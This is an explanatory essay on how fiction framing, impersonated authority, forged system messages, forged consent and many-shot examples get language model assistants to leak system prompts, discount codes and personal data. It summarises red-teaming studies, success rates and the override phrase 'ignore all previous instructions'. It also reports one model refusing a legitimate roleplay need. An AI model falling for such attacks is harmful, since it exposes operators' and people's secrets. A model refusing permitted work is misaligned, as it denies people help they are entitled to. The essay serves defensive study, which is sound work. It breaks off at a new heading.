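# Roleplay, impersonated authority and fabricated examples as ways to make language models reveal confidential information

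## What the assistant is asked to keep secret, and from whom

Companies use language models, which are programs that continue text, as chat assistants for customer support, tutoring or internal help desks. The company that deploys an assistant, called its operator, writes a system prompt that comes before every conversation. This text gives the model its role, its rules and often some facts that it should use but not repeat. Anyone who can type into the chat can try to get those facts out by putting the request in a story, posing as someone entitled to the answer, or filling the conversation with made-up examples of the assistant complying.

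A retailer might have a support assistant on its website. The system prompt sets the assistant's tone and explains the returns policy. It also contains the launch date of an unannounced product and a discount code for staff, neither of which customers should get. The date is included to keep the assistant from promising that the older product will stay in stock, and the code is included because employees use the same chat when they shop.

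### One stream of text

A customer sees separate messages in a chat window, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) containing the system prompt, the customer's messages, any retrieved documents, the results of tools and the assistant's own earlier replies. The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once. Special markers, or role tags, divide the sequence by source. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the user tag should mark text as coming from outside and possibly hostile, the assistant tag should mark it as the model's own output, and the tool tag should mark it as material to use but never to obey.

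The tags also mark which instructions take priority. Under a ranking called the instruction hierarchy, a model is trained to follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), arguing that models of the time often gave a stranger's message the same priority as the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, sets out a longer ranking, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's (its word for the operator), then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so a forged earlier reply should have none either. The *Model Spec* has changed since, but the main changes listed for August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such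 as conversations with teenagers.

In one of OpenAI's examples of conflicting instructions, the model has to withhold an answer from the user. A developer sets the model up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student and tells it to give hints, never the solution. The student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The developer outranks the student, so the correct reply is a hint about how to turn the problem into an equation, and a worked solution is a violation.

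Only the model's training enforces this. An operating system can deny a program access to a file, but a language model has only a learned tendency to give text under one tag more weight than text under another. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the role labels as conventions, not architectural separation. Ye and colleagues cite studies that moved an instruction from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. OpenAI conceded in the 2025 document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the rules in it.

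The set of labels is also short, and developers fix it when they train the model, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The retailer therefore cannot simply add a rank for "employee whose login we have checked". If a store manager and a customer both type into the chat, both of their messages get the user tag.

### Three kinds of secret

For an assistant, confidential information is anything in the context window that the operator, a user or a third party does not want revealed to the person asking. It comes in at least three kinds, which leak in different ways.

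An arbitrary code is the easiest secret to study because scoring only requires checking whether the string appears in the reply. For their audit of 363 models, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character string in the system prompt and counted only exact matches. They caution that a model that reveals a meaningless string would not necessarily reveal someone's bank details (and presumably the reverse holds too). The staff discount code has the same form as these strings, but it is worth money.

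The assistant may also be asked to keep the system prompt itself secret. Wallace and colleagues note that the prompt may contain carefully developed business logic, which the operator may regard as intellectual property, and that knowing it helps with other attacks. According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the security guidance of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), attackers can work out many of the rules without a verbatim copy by using the application and watching the results. Wallace and colleagues wanted their model to refuse a request to repeat its instructions, but still to answer a user who asked whether it had a browser tool.

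Leaks of facts about people or the business are harder to detect because these facts have no fixed wording. The retailer's assistant can leak the launch date by stating it, by placing the launch "just before the school holidays", by confirming a customer's guess, or by advising someone to wait three weeks before buying the older product. Searching its replies for the date would miss the last three.

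### Why this differs from refusing dangerous content

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. That task has little in common with keeping a secret, so a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. Helping with a weapon takes knowledge and some skill, whereas the model can disclose the launch date by copying it from the context window. The disclosed text is also harmless in itself, so a filter that looks for dangerous content will not flag a date in November. And whether the assistant should answer depends on who is asking. The retailer's press officer may have the date, but a customer may not until the retailer has announced the product publicly.

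The assistant usually cannot settle that last question from the conversation alone. The *Model Spec* notes that in applications built on OpenAI's API, the model cannot even know whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

Privacy scholars have a theory that fits this situation. Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum formulated in 2004, holds that information should flow only as the norms of its setting allow. It describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the subject (whom the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which sharing is acceptable. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which an assistant may properly use to arrange a delivery but not in a product-support request. Applied to the retailer, the parameters look like this:

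| Parameter | Launch date | Staff discount code |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The support assistant | The support assistant |
| Subject | The retailer | The retailer |
| Rightful recipient | Product and press teams; everyone after the announcement | Current employees |
| Information type | Commercial plan | Credential with a cash value |
| Transmission principle | For work on the launch, or after the announcement | For an employee's own purchase, after a check of identity |

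A model that never discloses anything does not count as keeping secrets well, because it withholds the code even from the employee who has a right to it.

### How earlier models did, and what has changed

An early attempt to measure language models against the theory now belongs to history, though its findings are still worth knowing. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, built a benchmark called ConfAIde and ran it on six models, among them the GPT-4 and ChatGPT of June 2023. It has four tiers:

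- The model rates how sensitive people would find a type of information, such as a social security number, with no context at all.
- It judges whether a flow of information meets people's expectations, given who collects the information and for what use.
- It reads one of 270 short stories in which one person confides in a second, who later meets a third person with something to gain from the secret. The model writes what the second person should say.
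- It reads one of 20 meeting transcripts in which colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins the call later, and then writes action items for that person and a summary for everyone.

The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's fell from 0.86 in the first tier to 0.10 in the third. GPT-4 disclosed the secret in 22% of the stories and ChatGPT in 93%, where a story counted as leaked if any of ten runs leaked. In the meeting summaries, the average leak rates across runs were 39% for GPT-4 and 57% for ChatGPT, and under the any-of-ten rule they rise to 80% and 85%. The models had been instructed to respect privacy, and nobody was attacking them.

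When Mireshghallah and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, it answered wrongly in only 4% of the stories. It could identify the norm and then break it in its next piece of writing. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4 leaked the secret in 24% of the stories with this instruction, compared with 22% without it. The researchers also inspected some of ChatGPT's reasoning that led to leaks. In just over half of these cases, it acknowledged the importance of privacy before revealing the secret, and in another 38% it wrongly assumed that the listener already knew.

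*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that further training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, a later benchmark for models that carry out tasks with tools. But *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which reviews the benchmarks that followed ConfAIde, notes that larger models and deeper reasoning do not solve the problem for agents that work from a company's documents.

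In ConfAIde, no one actively asked for the private information. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had two characters played by language models talk to each other. One held private information that the other wanted. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the asker had a right to it. Suppose the information is a shopper's home address. During a chat about laptops, the asker could be another shopper or a courier firm's employee who happens to be in the chat. After a purchase that needs delivery, the asker could be from the retailer's marketing team or the delivery team. Only the delivery team should get the address.

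Gemini 2.5 Flash, the baseline model, withheld the information in every conversation of the first type and shared it in every conversation of the last. All four models in the comparison disclosed information to the wrong person in conversations like the marketing team's, where the need for it was real. A fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, described the scenarios as attempts to obtain personal information and declined to play the characters, even when a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend.

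Ebead and colleagues do not attribute the difference to any single feature, because the models in this comparison are not the strongest now available and the activities differ between types of situation. Still, the retailer has reason to worry about a customer who mentions a real checkout page with a field for a discount code, since that request may well be harder to refuse than a bare demand for the code.

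### What has leaked in practice

In 2023, someone used a prompt injection, an input that overrides the operator's instructions, to recover the initial prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite this case, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list others. In a study from the same year, researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable, with consequences that included theft of the system prompt and free use of the underlying model. Ten vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities. A later study of 14,904 custom GPTs, the assistants that people build inside ChatGPT, found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

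Some people now extract system prompts as a hobby. Public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub hold those of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other products. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who calls himself a random guy from Iceland, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal theirs, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek news report from May 2026. The texts run from 2,300 to 27,000 words. Most of the rules concern personality or company policy; for example, one bars OpenAI's programming tool from bringing up goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

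These cases leave little doubt that strangers can extract system prompts from well-known products. They are weaker evidence that strangers can extract business facts or personal data, because the collections consist mostly of instructions. An operator whose discount code leaked would have little reason to announce it, so the public record may well understate such leaks.

OWASP says operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. In its view, the real fault is storing a password in the prompt or leaving the model to decide who may do what, rather than the disclosure itself. One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker gains little by learning the limit if the bank's own servers enforce it, but if only the chatbot does, the bank was already vulnerable before the prompt leaked.

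By that standard, the staff discount code should not be in the retailer's prompt, since checkout software can verify an employee's login. The launch date is less clear-cut, because the assistant uses it to avoid misleading customers. An assistant that handles orders also needs names, addresses and purchase histories in its context window, whatever the operator keeps out of the system prompt. A useful assistant will therefore have access to some secrets, and keeping them depends partly on how the model responds to pressure.

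### The three pressures

Fiction framing presents a request for confidential information as part of a story, game, simulation or assumed character. The assistant's answer then looks like a line of dialogue, but it still gives a real customer real information, such as a product's launch date.

Authority impersonation means claiming, without proof, to be someone entitled to the information, or quoting a policy that supposedly permits disclosure. In contextual integrity terms, the first misrepresents the recipient and the second misrepresents the transmission principle, the condition under which information may be shared.

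A many-shot attack fills the context window with many fabricated examples, called shots, each consisting of a request and a compliant answer. The attacker does not need to justify disclosure, because the attack relies on the model's tendency to continue the pattern.

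## Requests wrapped in fiction or roleplay

A customer who asks the retailer's assistant for the staff discount code will probably get a refusal. The customer can then ask for a short scene in which a new employee learns the code. The customer is no more entitled to the code than before, but the assistant now has a creative task in which the code would naturally appear.

### The forms it takes

Fiction framing has four main forms, which people often combine:

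- **An assumed character.** The user asks the model to answer as somebody else, usually somebody to whom the assistant's rules supposedly do not apply.
- **A story.** The model narrates, one of the characters knows the secret, and the plot calls for that character to say it.
- **A game.** The user sets up rules under which revealing the information, or confirming a guess at it, counts as a legitimate move.
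- **A simulation.** The model writes both sides of a conversation between someone who wants the information and an assistant that holds it. The user never asks for the secret, because the model composes the question as well as the answer. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues included this kind of self-play in their audit of 363 models.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) groups role play and fictional stories with requests that pose as research or a controlled experiment. It treats them as one family of jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model do what its training or its operator forbids. The researchers had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, for two hours each. Two of the nine tasks were to make the model reveal a hidden word and to extract parts of its system prompt, both of which the system prompt expressly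 prohibited. The 1,364 conversations contain about three adversarial prompts each, so a retailer that tests its assistant with only one story is being less persistent than the students typically were.

### Two explanations

Researchers usually explain jailbreaks by two weaknesses in training, which Giarrusso and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues.

One reason fictional requests can work is that they create competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow the user's instructions and to keep certain rules, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might ask for a scene in which a manager tells a new employee a code that the operator has told the model to keep secret. The more convincing the model makes the scene, the closer it comes to breaking the operator's rule. The outcome depends on how much weight training gave each aim.

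The other is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to more settings than its training in restraint does. A model learns to write screenplays, text adventures and interviews from an enormous body of text. If the examples that taught it to withhold secrets were mostly plain chat requests, it may not withhold them in a screenplay. Giarrusso and colleagues use the term for requests in disguised spelling or code, but the same reasoning applies to genres that those examples didn't cover.

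The explanations suggest different remedies. If the model's objectives compete, giving it a way to satisfy both should help. If the problem is a gap in training, the remedy is to train the model in the missing settings. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) offers some support for this second remedy. Its method trains a model to make the same safety decision whatever persona surrounds a request, which substantially reduced the success of persona-based jailbreaks while largely preserving the model's willingness to do harmless tasks. However, those jailbreaks sought harmful instructions, so the training might not teach a model to keep information such as a date confidential.

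### Why the story is no excuse

Fiction can make a difference to a request for dangerous content, because a story can work without the dangerous details. A novelist can have a villain threaten to poison a well without explaining the chemistry. Leaving out details doesn't work for a discount code, because the string is the whole secret and shoppers can still use it when a fictional character says it.

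The assistant can still write the scene without breaking the rule if it uses an obviously invented code. It would do better to leave out the launch date, because some customers may take even an invented date as a hint if it appears in a story on the retailer's own website.

### What the 2023 tests found

Pretending was already the standard method when researchers began to catalogue jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from a prompt-sharing website into ten patterns and three types. They define a pretending prompt as one that changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its intention, which is to get an answer to a forbidden question. Attention shifting changes the intention too, for example by turning the question into a translation exercise. Privilege escalation is an attempt to lift the restrictions outright.

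Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues studied, and 77.6% of those used no other technique. Privilege escalation appeared in 17.96% of all the prompts and attention shifting in 6.41%. Liu and colleagues say pretending is common partly because a new setting is easy to invent, while a jailbreak through translation requires knowledge of a second language.

These percentages measure popularity among prompts that people thought worth sharing. To measure success, the researchers put 40 questions from eight subject areas to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using every prompt five times. OpenAI did not restrict two of the areas. For the other six, the paper's counts give success rates of 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% for GPT-4. None of the questions involved a secret in the context window, and even those about privacy concerned matters such as monitoring employees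 with facial recognition.

An early experiment on five OpenAI models, from the GPT-3 series to GPT-4, more closely resembled the retailer's problem. The model played Bob, and Alice had given him a password and told him not to share it with anyone. The experimenters played Alice and also Charlie, who asked Bob for the password indirectly. They ran each version of the dialogue 30 times per model.

GPT-4 kept the password secret in every run of the basic version. When the script had Charlie first ask for it directly and Bob refuse, GPT-4 withstood the later indirect request in only 63% of runs. The same change lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 50% to 10% but raised that of text-davinci-002, an older model, from 3% to 50%. When Charlie first asked about the time instead, GPT-4 kept the password secret in 100% of runs and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 80%.

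The characters' names also affected the results. In the version with the earlier refusal, calling the three Jane, Mark and Luke cut GPT-4's rate from 63% to 33% and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 10% to 73%. With 30 runs per version, a difference of less than about 25 points could be chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's increase is probably too large to be explained that way.

The experimenters suspected that an ordinary question about the time made the dialogue resemble a conversation between sensible people, and that without it the text resembled a story in which somebody gets tricked. In a plausible continuation of such a story, Bob falls for the trick. The experimenters had no explanation for the effect of the names. These models are long out of date and their percentages do not apply to current ones, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust any result based on a single wording.

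### The custom GPT study

Custom GPTs let researchers attack published products. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reports that adversarial prompts exposed almost the entire system prompt of most GPTs tested and retrieved the files their creators had uploaded.

The larger study mentioned earlier, of 14,904 custom GPTs, also tested roleplay. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, used a set prompt for each of seven threats and scored every reply as vulnerable or not. They report rates of 96.51% for roleplay and 92.90% for system prompt leakage, slightly higher than in their abstract. The roleplay figure is easy to misread because both percentages are based on 4,648 GPTs, the total of the study's counts by category, not on all 14,904.

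The roleplay prompt used a nostalgic scene to ask for instructions for making explosives, so it tested whether fiction gets dangerous content out of a model. The researchers tested system prompt extraction separately, with a different prompt. Neither figure measures how often models reveal secrets when asked through fiction, and multiplying or averaging the two would not give that rate.

Success varied widely with the kind of fiction used. Telling GPTs to adopt an identity free of all ethical constraints worked on only 5.98% of them, while the nostalgic scene, which included no mention of breaking rules, worked on nearly all of them. The unconstrained persona was notorious by then, and Liu and colleagues had already attributed the failure of its older versions to OpenAI's countermeasures.

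Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent the prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.5 failed the roleplay test, while o1, o1-pro and two versions of o3-mini passed it. None of the eight leaked a system prompt. The researchers conclude that customisation can weaken a model's defences, and that the few GPTs that resisted everything did so because of their creators' precautions. That may be right, but a GPT whose creator never asked for secrecy also counts as vulnerable under this scoring. The creators also built their GPTs between November 2023 and January 2024, apparently on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

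### Secrets that colour a story

A model can give away a secret word in its writing without using it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The story did not have to relate to the word, and no user tried to extract it. The 15 words included concrete objects (violin, lighthouse), abstract ideas (patience, freedom) and more mundane terms such as invoice.

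The researchers measured leakage in two ways. In the forced-choice test, a reader model saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the open test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word without a list of candidates. The same model served as writer and reader, except in a separate check. In another version, the researchers gave the writer a stronger instruction to avoid every theme, image or word choice associated with the secret.

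| Model | Forced choice, "do not reveal" | Forced choice, "avoid all associations" | Exact word guessed in open test, "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
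| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

None of the stories contained the secret word. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens, and the reader guessed the word on its first attempt.

The scores well below 50% also leak information, since reversing the reader's answers recovers most of it. Under the stronger instruction, most models avoided the secret so strongly that the reader reliably chose the wrong story. Opus, given the secret word "patience", wrote about a man who hurls plates and drives too fast. The instruction did protect the secret from a reader who was given no candidates, as correct guesses in the open test fell from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210.

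Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence is weaker for two of them. When the reader had to tell a story with a secret from a story without one, Gemini's score did not differ from chance. Two other models that read GPT-5.4's stories scored 43% and 50%, and Holtzman and West doubt that other models can detect whatever signal those stories contain.

The proposed explanation is that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. A story requires dozens of small choices about setting, names and events, and when two options are about equally good, the word in the prompt can influence which one the model picks. This fits the results for other kinds of writing. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models kept telling the same ones (Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets). Among the five-paragraph essays, only Llama's leaked. Leakage from stories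 increased with model size. Stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave no detectable signal, but with 70 billion the reader was right 84% of the time.

Single words in very short prompts are very different from real business information. Holtzman and West note that other influences in a longer prompt might mask the secret, and even in their own tests, the four leakiest models fell to between 60% and 70% when the secrets were less distinctive nouns. For the retailer, the danger depends on the kind of secret. A November launch has a theme that could influence a story, while a random discount code does not. A reader guessing the launch month also has only twelve options, which is closer to the forced-choice test than to the open one.

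A filter that searches replies for the launch date would miss a story whose autumn setting hints at it. A stricter instruction might make the model choose summer settings suspiciously often, which could also be a clue. Telling the model to think of another word instead worked better for some models, though only partly for most of them. It seems simpler to keep the launch date from any assistant that writes stories, or to keep a support assistant from writing them, since few customers would ask it for one.

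### When the operator wants a character

Some operators cannot forbid fiction because it is part of their product. A games company, for example, does not want a model playing a villain to drop the character at every odd question. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to their assigned roles, includes a specification for a lich-king, an undead ruler in a fantasy game. The character should treat the game world as real and reinterpret any question about the game or the prompt as something that makes sense within that world. A model that acknowledges such a question, even briefly, before returning to the character is marked as a partial failure.

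Staying in character could help with secrecy, since a player who asks for the system prompt should get an answer about the king's realm. But the specification also lists real-world signals that override the fiction, such as a safeword, a request to stop or a sign of distress. Confidential information needs an equally explicit exception, because otherwise a player might find a question whose most faithful in-character answer reveals it.

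Several studies have found that models become somewhat less safe as they get better at playing characters. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) links this trade-off to villain characters. *Beware of Your Po!* reports that training 95 models to play particular roles noticeably reduced their safety, by an amount that varied with the character's traits. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a method that makes immoral characters more convincing. It acknowledges that this gives a malicious user more to exploit, and leaves the balance between convincing acting and safety to whoever deploys the model.

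Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, tried to improve both safety and consistency with the role without retraining the model. One model attacks the character, another plays it, and a judge scores the replies. The system turns each failure into three kinds of written guidance: general safety rules, advice on how the character would decline, and examples of replies that were both safe and in character. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the relevant guidance and adds it to the prompt. The method aims to maximise J = S × C, where S scores safety and C scores consistency with the role. Because the two scores are multiplied, a reply that gets zero on either gets zero overall, which penalises both flat refusals that break character and perfectly acted disclosures.

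The role score below is the average of two measures from RoleBench, a role-playing benchmark. One measures how well the model follows instructions in general, and the other measures how well it knows the role.

| Model | Role score | Refused plain harmful requests | Refused jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 | 96.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6 | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
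| Qwen3-235B | 22.3 | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.1 | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Kimi-K2 with the added guidance | 35.4 | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The unaided models show a loose trade-off between playing a role well and refusing jailbreaks. The two with the highest role scores refused the fewest jailbreaks, but GPT-5.2 does not fit the pattern, and the role scores are so close that other differences between the models could easily explain the trade-off. The gain for Kimi-K2 is clearer because both scores rose for the same model.

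It is uncertain how much this helps against fiction, because the jailbreak column averages two attacks that hide a request in a cipher or in program code. The requests were also for harmful content rather than confidential information. An operator could add a rule about confidential information to the same guidance, but Liao and colleagues did not test one.

Operators can also put checks outside the character, where the role doesn't influence them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of character models in production, describes classifiers that screen each new character, then screen prompts and replies during conversation. The system rejects any new character that fails a required rule. These classifiers look for unsafe content, so a leaked discount code would pass unless the operator added a check for it.

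*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that depends less on content. When an attack succeeds, the system stores a rule that describes the structure of the wrapper and ignores the harmful topic. This substantially reduced successful attacks across four families of jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests did not increase as the rules accumulated. A defence that recognises wrappers is promising for protecting secrets, since a leaked launch date has no harmful topic to detect, though Hu and Hooi evaluated theirs on harmful outputs. It would suit the retailer better than the games company, because the games company's honest customers also begin by asking the model to play a character.

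## Posing as a supervisor or quoting an invented policy

A customer can also ask for the staff discount code outright and give a reason the assistant should reveal it. This is harder to handle than a story, because the reason may be true. The retailer employs store managers, and some of them use the same chat window as customers.

### What an asker can fake

A user makes an identity claim by saying that they manage a store, work in the IT department or wrote the assistant's instructions. If the claim is true, no rule needs to change for the user to get the code, because employees are already allowed to have it.

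A user who quotes an invented policy claims that the rules allow disclosure, and may be honest about who they are. They might paste in a memo, cite a law on access to data, or mention that head office lifted the launch embargo that morning. In a variant called forged consent, the user claims that the person the information concerns has agreed to its release.

A forged system message misrepresents where the text comes from. The user types text formatted like the retailer's instructions, perhaps announcing a test mode that suspends the usual rules. If the model treats that text as coming from the retailer, the user's identity and the retailer's real policy no longer matter.

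People mix these freely, but a tester should try them separately, since a model that resists one may fall for another.

### Why the conversation cannot settle it

An impostor can type the same sentence as an honest manager. Including an employee number, an email signature or details of stockroom procedure doesn't prove the writer's identity, because an outsider can supply all of these after some research. An outsider can also fake a pasted memo, and even a genuine one may be out of date or meant for another department.

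A bank clerk can check someone's identity by asking for a passport or calling back on a number the bank already holds. The assistant can do something comparable only if the operator has given it a tool, such as a lookup of the logged-in account, so that the evidence comes from the tool rather than from the person making the claim. Testers put a password in the system prompt to give the model something to compare with what the user types, but the password is then another secret the assistant has to keep.

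A forged system message differs in one respect, because the application can identify who wrote it. In the message format that OpenAI describes, the application sets the role of every message from outside, so a user can't create a system message by typing the word "system". The context window therefore already contains a tag with the message's true role, but it is uncertain how much that tag influences the model.

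Refusing every claim is no way out either, since some askers are entitled to the code.

### How a model works out who is speaking

Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model treats text from an untrusted source as if it came from a trusted one because the text sounds like that source. The earlier studies that moved instructions between roles could not show whether the models mistook the source or identified it correctly and ignored the ranking. To distinguish these possibilities, Ye and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token while producing an answer.

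Ye and colleagues use a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations which role the model has assigned to a token. They trained it on passages of non-conversational web text, wrapping each passage in turn in five different tags: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. Ordinary chats would not have worked as training data, because the text under the user tag also reads like something a user would write. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, the usual name for a model's reasoning before it answers.

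The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness on average, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The reasoning again scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, so the scores matched the style of the text rather than its tags when the two conflicted.

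The same was true of users' own words. When the researchers moved users' messages from 200 real conversations into tool tags, the messages still had a Userness of 76% to 88% in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

A plain statement about the text's source also worked, with no need to imitate a style. Ye and colleagues took web pages that an agent had to summarise and hid in them a fixed command to send a private file to an outside server. They wrote 212 different framings for the command and measured the Userness of the command alone. Framings that declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

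The probe readings also predicted which attacks would work, before the model had produced a single word of its reply:

| Test | Attempts | Success in the lowest-scoring group | Success in the highest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in a web page, grouped by Userness | 1,000 | 2% | 70% |
| Harmful request with forged reasoning, grouped by CoTness | 626 | 9% | 90% |

Even among framings that named the user, attacks succeeded more often when Userness was higher, so the probe detects more than the presence of a declaration. The forged reasoning allowed a cleaner test of cause. When the researchers rewrote the forgeries in a neutral style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style but made the argument absurd, success was 60%, nearly the same as the 63% for plausible arguments.

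The probability that a token counts as system text fell steadily with its distance from the start of the context window, and inserting real system tags further along did not raise it. On this measure, a system message late in a chat may not gain the operator's full authority, whether it is forged or a genuine reminder from the retailer.

Ye and colleagues probed mid-sized models, and larger ones may separate the roles better. None of the tests involved a chat user claiming to have a certain job.

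### When the label is right and the claim still works

When a customer says that she manages a store, her message is under the user tag and sounds like a user's. The model can correctly identify it as user text and still act on it, so role confusion does not explain this kind of failure. A more likely explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people usually do what someone in authority asks.

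Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me a Jerk*, tested this in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic, with or without one of seven classic persuasion techniques. Compliance averaged 33% without a technique and 72% with one. To test the appeal to authority, they mentioned either a famous AI developer or somebody with no knowledge of the field. Mentioning the developer raised compliance with the lidocaine request from about 5% to about 95%. A pilot with the larger GPT-4o showed a much weaker effect, so the result may not apply to other models. The study also did not test requests for confidential information.

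### Forged consent in a simulation

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) study a problem closer to the retailer's. They set up three language-model agents. The first shares private information with the second, which has to protect it, and the third tries to get the second to reveal it. The agents communicate through imitations of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion.

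A stronger model then alternated between improving the attacker and the guard. It read the transcripts, rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the changes that made the guard leak more. It then revised the guard's instructions in the same way, looking for a single set of rules that worked in every scenario. Zhang and Yang ran this search in five scenarios, which they chose because the guard leaked almost nothing in response to a plain request.

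The table below shows leak velocity. A run scores 100% if the guard gives away every sensitive item in its first action, less if the items come out later, and zero if nothing leaks. Leak rates, which ignore timing, were typically five to ten points higher when the researchers measured both. The search used GPT-4.1 mini as the guard, and the other columns show the scores when a different model acted as the guard with the same instructions.

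| Attacker's approach | Guard's rule | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | General care with privacy | 3.4% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 21.3% |
| Claims of consent, false urgency | General care with privacy | 76.0% | 52.2% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| Claims of consent, false urgency | Get consent from the person concerned | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
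| Poses as the person concerned | Get consent from the person concerned | 42.2% | 6.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Poses as the person concerned | Check who sent each message | 7.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 16.1% |

At first the attacker claimed that the person had agreed, and the guard believed it. The new rule made the guard wait for explicit confirmation from that person, so the attacker sent the confirmation from its own account under the person's name. Zhang and Yang remark that this would never fool a human, who would see the wrong address. It fooled the guard because the rule told it to look for consent, and the message granted consent.

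The final rule is a fixed sequence of steps. At each step, the guard checks the sender's identity and contacts the person concerned if necessary. This nearly closed the gap for the mid-sized and large GPT-4.1 models, but made hardly any difference for GPT-4.1 nano or two open models. The researchers suspect that weaker models cannot follow such a detailed procedure reliably. A retailer that moves its assistant to a cheaper model should therefore test the old instructions again.

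The instructions also transferred to 100 scenarios that the search had not used. The best adapted impersonation attacks reached a leak velocity of 32.4% against the consent rule, and the sender check cut this to 4.9%. Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation outside the simulation, on a real Outlook account that GPT-5.1 was operating through a browser. The agent accepted an obviously spoofed message as consent in three of five trials and flagged it as suspicious in the other two. Five trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the failure is not limited to the simulation.

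In all these cases, the context window contained evidence against the impostor because emails include the sender's address. The retailer's chat includes no such identifying information unless the operator adds it.

### Agents that hold money and passwords

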